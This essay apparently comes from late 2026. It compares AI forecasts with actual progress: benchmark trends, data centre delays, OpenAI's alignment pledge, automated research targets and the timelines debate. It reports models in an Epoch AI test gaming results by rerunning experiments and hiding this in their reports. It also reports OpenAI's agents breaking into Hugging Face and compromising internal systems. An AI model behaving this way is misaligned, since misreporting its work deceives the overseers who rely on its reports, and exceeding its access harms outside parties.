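A more detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI companies automate programming early in 2027 and reach superhuman AI by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the group published in February 2026, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

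The slowest measure was SWE-Bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. The group averaged them by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a speed of 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%.

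By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fallen far short. The scenario's largest error was overestimating how preoccupied the public would become with AI. The group also wrote that China had not merged its AI companies' projects into one national effort, though the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. The group calculated that at 75% of the scenario's speed, AI would fully automate programming in mid-2027.

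The scenario's writers graded it themselves, which is a reason for caution, although they concluded that they had been too optimistic. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, also grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. This record is hard to interpret without probabilities, because a 48% success rate is poor for a forecaster who was nearly sure of each prediction but good for one who deliberately picked long shots.

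### November 2026

Two events in November 2026 exceeded most of these forecasters' expectations. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can still compare models that have mastered the older tests. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. In August the AI Futures Project had assumed that the index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 174 in about June 2027.

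One model above a trend line is weak evidence that the trend has changed, because companies release models at irregular intervals. But extending the line, the method that did so well in the 2022 contest, would still have given a forecast that was too low.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the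 search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had already solved another of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers had expected AI to reach an even chance of solving a problem of this kind in about 2050.

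By 2025 experts expected it sooner, but their forecasts were still too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median member of a panel of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* puts the figure for 2030 at 20%. If that 20% was spread evenly over five years, the panel gave only about a 5% chance that it would happen by the autumn of 2026.

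An outside view would have given nearly the same answer. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which implied about an 18% chance of another solution in the next five. The estimate failed because it was based only on people working without AI models.

The forecasting website Metaculus had asked a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which required the AI to work independently and its proof to be published in a mathematics journal. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Because Alpöge guided the AI, his proof may not count, so those forecasters may turn out to have been less wrong than the panel.

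### Why did forecasters start to expect too little?

The results differ partly because different people were forecasting. The promises of 1983 came from officials who needed money from Congress, while Steinhardt's forecasters earned prizes for accuracy. Comparing similar groups is fairer. Michie's survey suggests that ordinary researchers in the 1970s were much more cautious than the famous optimists, and in the 2020s ordinary researchers were too cautious. People who publish bold scenarios expected progress too early in both periods, but their error has shrunk from decades to perhaps months so far. AI has therefore progressed faster relative to what each group expected.

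The main reason is probably that researchers found methods that improve with more computing power. Faster computers did little for expert systems, but a neural network can use the extra speed to learn from more examples. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's computing capacity for AI is doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year and almost 400 in five years. Forecasters who rely on AI's recent progress can easily underestimate the effect of such growth.

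But computing power grew for decades before it did much for AI, and almost nobody knew in advance when it would start to matter. A forecaster in 1995 who expected faster chips to produce thinking machines within ten years would have been wrong for the same reason as DARPA. This explanation therefore justifies higher expectations only as long as current methods keep improving with more computing power, which nobody can prove they will.

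Mathematics and programming also suit programs that learn by trial and error, because a computer can check the answers. A program can attempt a million problems, and researchers can reward it for each correct solution without reading any of them. A robot that folds clothes must practise in the real world or in an imperfect simulation, and it may take months to learn whether a program gave a commander good advice. This may be why the 2016 survey's forecasts were too late for essays and too early for laundry, although essays have no single correct answer and progress on them came more from the huge amount of text available for training.

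### Benchmarks and real work

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes programs mastering within months tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. It is much less clear that forecasters now underestimate how useful AI is. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Revenue forecasts have missed in both directions. AI companies earned twice as much in 2025 as even a group of unusually optimistic forecasters expected, which counts against Patel's view. But *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard*, which grades a well-known optimistic essay of 2024, found in June 2026 that revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year the essay had sketched.

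Estimates of how much AI helps programmers today vary so widely that it is hard to judge whether forecasts of its usefulness were too high or too low. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff thought, on average, that AI made them four times as fast at coding. It also cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which measured a gain of between 4% and 20%. METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a great deal were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. One of the forecasters settled on a factor of two.

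Driverless taxis show that a working technology can still spread slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because a company has to satisfy a new set of regulations in each city. He expects nearly complete adoption eventually. Waymo's first public driverless rides came thirteen years after the Urban Challenge, and five years later Waymo still served only a handful of cities. Forecasts based only on how well the cars drove would have predicted widespread adoption too early.

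*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the most direct recent comparison of test results with performance at work. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The models included the top two on its capabilities index, one of which had beaten the trend days before. Epoch AI is a single research organisation, and its work may be harder to automate than most. Still, its staff know both the index and the job well, and they evidently do not treat a record score on the index as proof that a model can do the job.

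## Which lessons of the three projects apply to AI today?

"AI progress" can mean the construction of data centres, companies' promises to deliver a system by a certain date, or the general growth in what AI models can do. Data centres are ordinary large projects, so the record of earlier projects is a good guide to them. The companies' promises resemble those of DARPA and Henry Markram. The growth in capabilities follows no single plan, so there is no schedule for judging whether it is late.

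### Data centres

The best-documented site, in Abilene, Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centres in the United States. The builder, Crusoe, started work in June 2024. In March 2025 Crusoe (2025) expected to power up the first two buildings in the first half of that year and finish all eight, with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, by mid-2026. The first two were roughly on time. According to Converge Digest, Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, and both buildings came online just over a year after construction began.

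The other six have taken longer. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that half the site was running. Five days later, Oracle published a figure that implied much less, and Epoch AI went back to counting only the first two buildings, or about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it also moved its estimate for the last two from July to November. On that estimate, construction would take about 29 months instead of 24, a delay of about a fifth, which is small for a large project. But outsiders who study satellite images professionally had overestimated the running capacity by a factor of two, so public figures for other sites may be wrong too.

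A larger site, in Shackelford County, Texas, may be further behind. Its developer, Vantage, said the first building would be ready in the second half of 2026. According to index.vn, SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, estimated in the spring that December 2027 was the earliest likely date if work continued at an average pace. OpenAI and Oracle replied that work was going as planned. Epoch AI found that workers were already roofing the building in mid-April, so SynMax's date looks rather pessimistic. However, the building also needs electricity before it can open, and the site will rely on its own gas power plant.

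Power is already a problem at Project Jupiter, a 2.2-gigawatt Stargate site in New Mexico. State regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply it, and Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a formal warning that events outside its control might prevent it from meeting a contract. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), which describes the notice, also lists slow permits, opposition from residents, and shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections. Oracle still says it will meet its original date, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

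Estimates of how many projects are late depend on which projects the analysts count. In February the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 American data centres due in 2026, with a combined capacity of 16 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30% to 50% of them to be late or never built. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to TechSpot. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. It thinks Sightline mostly counted heavily publicised projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be late. The dispute resembles the one over Flyvbjerg's sample of transport projects, and SemiAnalysis has a good point about the percentage. But delays by inexperienced developers still matter, because these developers are building almost half of the planned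 American capacity, according to a Bloomberg columnist quoted by The Week.

Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of the planned capacity may materialise in the near term. Suppose companies have 100 units of computing capacity and plan to add another 100 over seven months, which would continue the recent pace of growth. If only half of the addition arrives, they have 150 units, which they would have reached after about four months on the original plan, so they are about three months behind. If the same thing happened in every seven-month period, capacity would double every 12 months instead of every seven, which would slow AI down noticeably but not stop it.

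A data centre is also useful before it is finished. A tokamak with eight of its nine vessel sectors cannot hold a plasma, but a company with seven of eight buildings has most of its planned computing power. Companies can move work between sites, too. OpenAI gave up a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring site. A delay at one site is therefore much weaker evidence about AI as a whole than a delay to the vacuum vessel is about ITER.

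### OpenAI's four-year plan for alignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI set itself the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, which may become much harder when the systems are smarter than the people checking them. OpenAI set up a team led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

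The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a huge scale. They would train it on work that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help judge it. They would then search its behaviour and internal workings for signs of problems. They would also deliberately train some badly behaved models to check that their methods could catch them.

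OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success was not guaranteed. A footnote said that a solution would have to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. This was a better test than DARPA or the Human Brain Project had offered for their largest goals, because people outside the company would judge whether it had succeeded.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Six people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, or whether the team would get it evenly over four years or mostly at the end. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's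 questions. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had said publicly that his team was "struggling for compute".

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year. If its capacity had grown at that rate since the announcement, it would have been 27 times as large by July 2026, and OpenAI could have kept its entire promise late with about 0.7% of it.

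The four years do not end until July 2027, but the original goal now looks very unlikely to be met. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that develop better AI systems. Other teams at OpenAI have continued to work on alignment since this one ended. Nobody can tell whether four years would have been enough with the promised resources, since the team did not get them. The planning fallacy is therefore at most part of the explanation. A funder judging such a promise should ask who can take the money away, as well as whether the science is ready.

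### The research intern and the researcher

OpenAI did better with a more modest promise. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

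OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on their own) were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human in the research organisation. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the number of experiments per researcher was at a record high. However, these figures measure how much the researchers used the agents, and an agent can run for many hours without doing good work. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded the result.

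The success rates are better evidence. They generally rose between January and July on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could check. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. OpenAI's definition includes human direction, but this suggests the intern needs a lot of supervision. OpenAI probably met its target, though the target was loose. OpenAI also reported the result, which DARPA never did for its 1983 targets.

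An independent test also found rapid improvement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and that task is easy to score by timing the program.

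Discovering a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this in October. The researchers chose a recently published training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper on that technique to invent one that beat an existing baseline, and gave them 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips but no internet access.

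OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and correcting for the lost time reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a typical random variation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will score about 53, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works. Fable 5 described its repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but barely mentioned them in its report. People would therefore have to check everything the models produced, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

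The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still did not fully match its result. This suggests carrying out an idea is a bottleneck too. Epoch AI tested only one technique, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Owen and Bye also write that progress has been "exceptionally fast" and that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

In December 2026, AI can do much of the work of a supervised assistant but cannot yet do the job of an independent researcher. OpenAI has 15 months left to meet its target. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated AI research by late 2027. That is only weak evidence about OpenAI's prospects, because the forecast concerns a different company and a different test.

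### Why AI may be different

METR has also estimated the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figures in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) rise from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months. If the trend continued until March 2028, AI would complete about half of the tasks that take a person three months. Nothing in Strategic Computing's work on vision or expert systems improved nearly this fast.

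It has surprised forecasters as well. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 448* that Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI timelines for years, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and by early March thought those for software engineering were "much too conservative". Other recent forecasts of AI capabilities on difficult tests have also been too low more often than too high.

Competition is one reason to expect AI to avoid the fate of the three projects. Europe had one Human Brain Project, and the world is building one ITER, but if OpenAI fails to build an automated researcher, Anthropic or Google may succeed. If five companies each had an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83%. However, the companies' chances are not independent, because they use similar methods and buy similar chips. If they all depend on the same method and it stops improving,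 the chance that at least one succeeds could be close to a single company's 30%.

The companies also have far more money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about ten times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in a decade, without adjusting for inflation. Much of this money depends on customers, who can leave if a product is useless. DARPA's parallel computers had few customers. But expert systems had paying customers in the 1980s, so having them doesn't guarantee progress.

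Researchers measure AI models within days of their release, so a company would struggle to hide a method's failure for ten years. Frequent measurement also helped speech recognition, DARPA's most successful work on AI software. The danger is that companies optimise for the tests. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the leading companies work directly on a new benchmark once researchers realise that their current techniques can raise the score. The score then rises faster than the model's general usefulness.

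The most important difference is probably that neural networks, unlike expert systems, have kept improving with more computing power. This is a strong reason to expect more progress over the next few years, but that progress may slow if data centre construction does.

### Why the comparison may still hold

Companies, like the planners of the three projects, have good reasons to make bold claims. Bellan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* that Altman announced the targets on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that the same announcement included a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. Every company may be honest in its forecasts, but the selection effect still applies because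 investors choose among companies partly by those forecasts.

There is also evidence that improving one part of a job does not improve the whole job by a similar amount. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

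| Output per developer | With AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and his colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

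A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on checking it, both starting at 1 and both equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output Y is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If X grows 17-fold, Y rises by 26%, and no amount of extra code could raise it any further. But if H doubles as well, so does Y. (The full model has several stages, and the equal weights are only for illustration.)

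Even the extra releases may not have been worth much. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data do not show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest benefits could be. Developers may have adopted the tools just as they were about to become busier, although the researchers checked for this in several ways.

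The result resembles DARPA's difficulty with integration, but the cause is different. General vision and the generic expert system did not work well enough by themselves, so there was little to integrate. AI models write working code, and the remaining bottleneck is mostly human review. There is more hope of solving this problem, because better models may take over some of the review too. The first generation of tools raised releases by 10%, and all three generations together raised them by 30%, so the effect on finished software is growing, but much more slowly than the amount of code.

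Reliability limits how much work models can take over. If a project consists of four tasks in a row and a model has a 50% chance of completing each, it will finish the whole project only 6% of the time. If someone can tell immediately whether a task has succeeded and let the model try each one up to five times, the chance rises to 88%, provided the attempts are independent. The misleading reports in Epoch AI's test are serious because repeated attempts are of little use when nobody can tell which one worked.

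### The argument over timelines

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used the history of AI to argue for longer timelines in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She wrote that the field has repeatedly gone from excitement to disappointment, including during the boom in expert systems, partly because researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, although the remaining steps may be completely different in kind.

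Mitchell wrote this before ChatGPT. A single model can now write essays, program and prove theorems, so it is harder to dismiss each success as narrow. Sceptics now concentrate on work that tests leave out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Real research also requires deciding what is worth trying and whether a result means anything. In one recent experiment, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. If this weakness lasts, AI will keep improving on tests while research speeds up only moderately, and forecasts of explosive acceleration will fail much as DARPA's did.

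Those who expect faster progress reply that much of AI research is not so open-ended. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes it as largely making software more efficient, testing experiments and building interfaces. Most of this is software engineering, which AI already does well. Jack Clark, who has an interest in the question as a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in Import AI that AI has shown little evidence of the rare insights that change a field. But he thinks better engineering alone would bring major changes, such as companies that move faster and need less labour.

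The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the work is engineering. If engineering takes up 80% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If engineering takes up half the time, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant engineering would only double the speed. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and warns that overall progress will probably be slower than one would expect from its figures for coding.

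The three projects do not settle this dispute. Gwern Branwen argues that Strategic Computing failed because the computers and datasets of the 1980s were thousands of times too small. That obstacle has gone, so his explanation favours those who expect rapid progress. The projects' histories give reason to doubt a precise date such as March 2028, which depends on research nobody has done yet, but much less reason to expect a delay of decades.

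### Late safety and early danger

Someone who has read about ITER and Strategic Computing may decide to add a few years to every date AI companies give. This is cautious when the promise is about safety work. If a company says it will solve alignment by 2027, a government that expects it to take longer will prepare other protections. If the company turns out to be right, the government has wasted some effort.

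Treating a forecast of dangerous capabilities the same way is reckless. A government that expects the danger to come later than forecast will delay its preparations, and if the forecast is right, the protections will not be ready in time.

Applying the same correction to both forecasts can even make the situation look safer than the companies say it is. In the following invented example, a company says at the end of 2026 that it will have a reliable safety method in two years and a dangerously capable system in three.

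| | Company's dates | Both take twice as long | Only the safety method takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety method ready | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Dangerous system ready | End of 2029 | End of 2032 | End of 2029 |
| Result | One year to spare | Two years to spare | One year without protection |

The last column describes a realistic possibility. OpenAI's alignment team did not get the computing power it was promised, while the company met its target for an automated research intern. OpenAI has also written that it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace with capabilities.

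Companies sometimes slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. In August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. In the following week, its researchers used 59% less computing power for that type of training on Astra-class models, but they made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. A restriction on one model may therefore delay AI development much less than it seems to.

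An automated researcher could work on alignment as well as on more powerful models, which was the idea behind OpenAI's 2023 plan. If it is late, some of the danger from more powerful models and some of the help with alignment will be late too. Which comes first would then depend largely on how the company divides its computing power between the two kinds of work.

A government should still estimate the chance of danger as accurately as it can, without exaggerating it, and then consider how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose being unprepared for the danger would lead to 50 units of harm, and security measures that do 1 unit of harm would prevent all of it. The measures are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2%. If the only effective protection is to stop a useful technology, which would do 20 units of harm, the chance has to be above 40%. A forecast too uncertain to justify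 a halt can therefore easily be strong enough to justify outside testing and better security.
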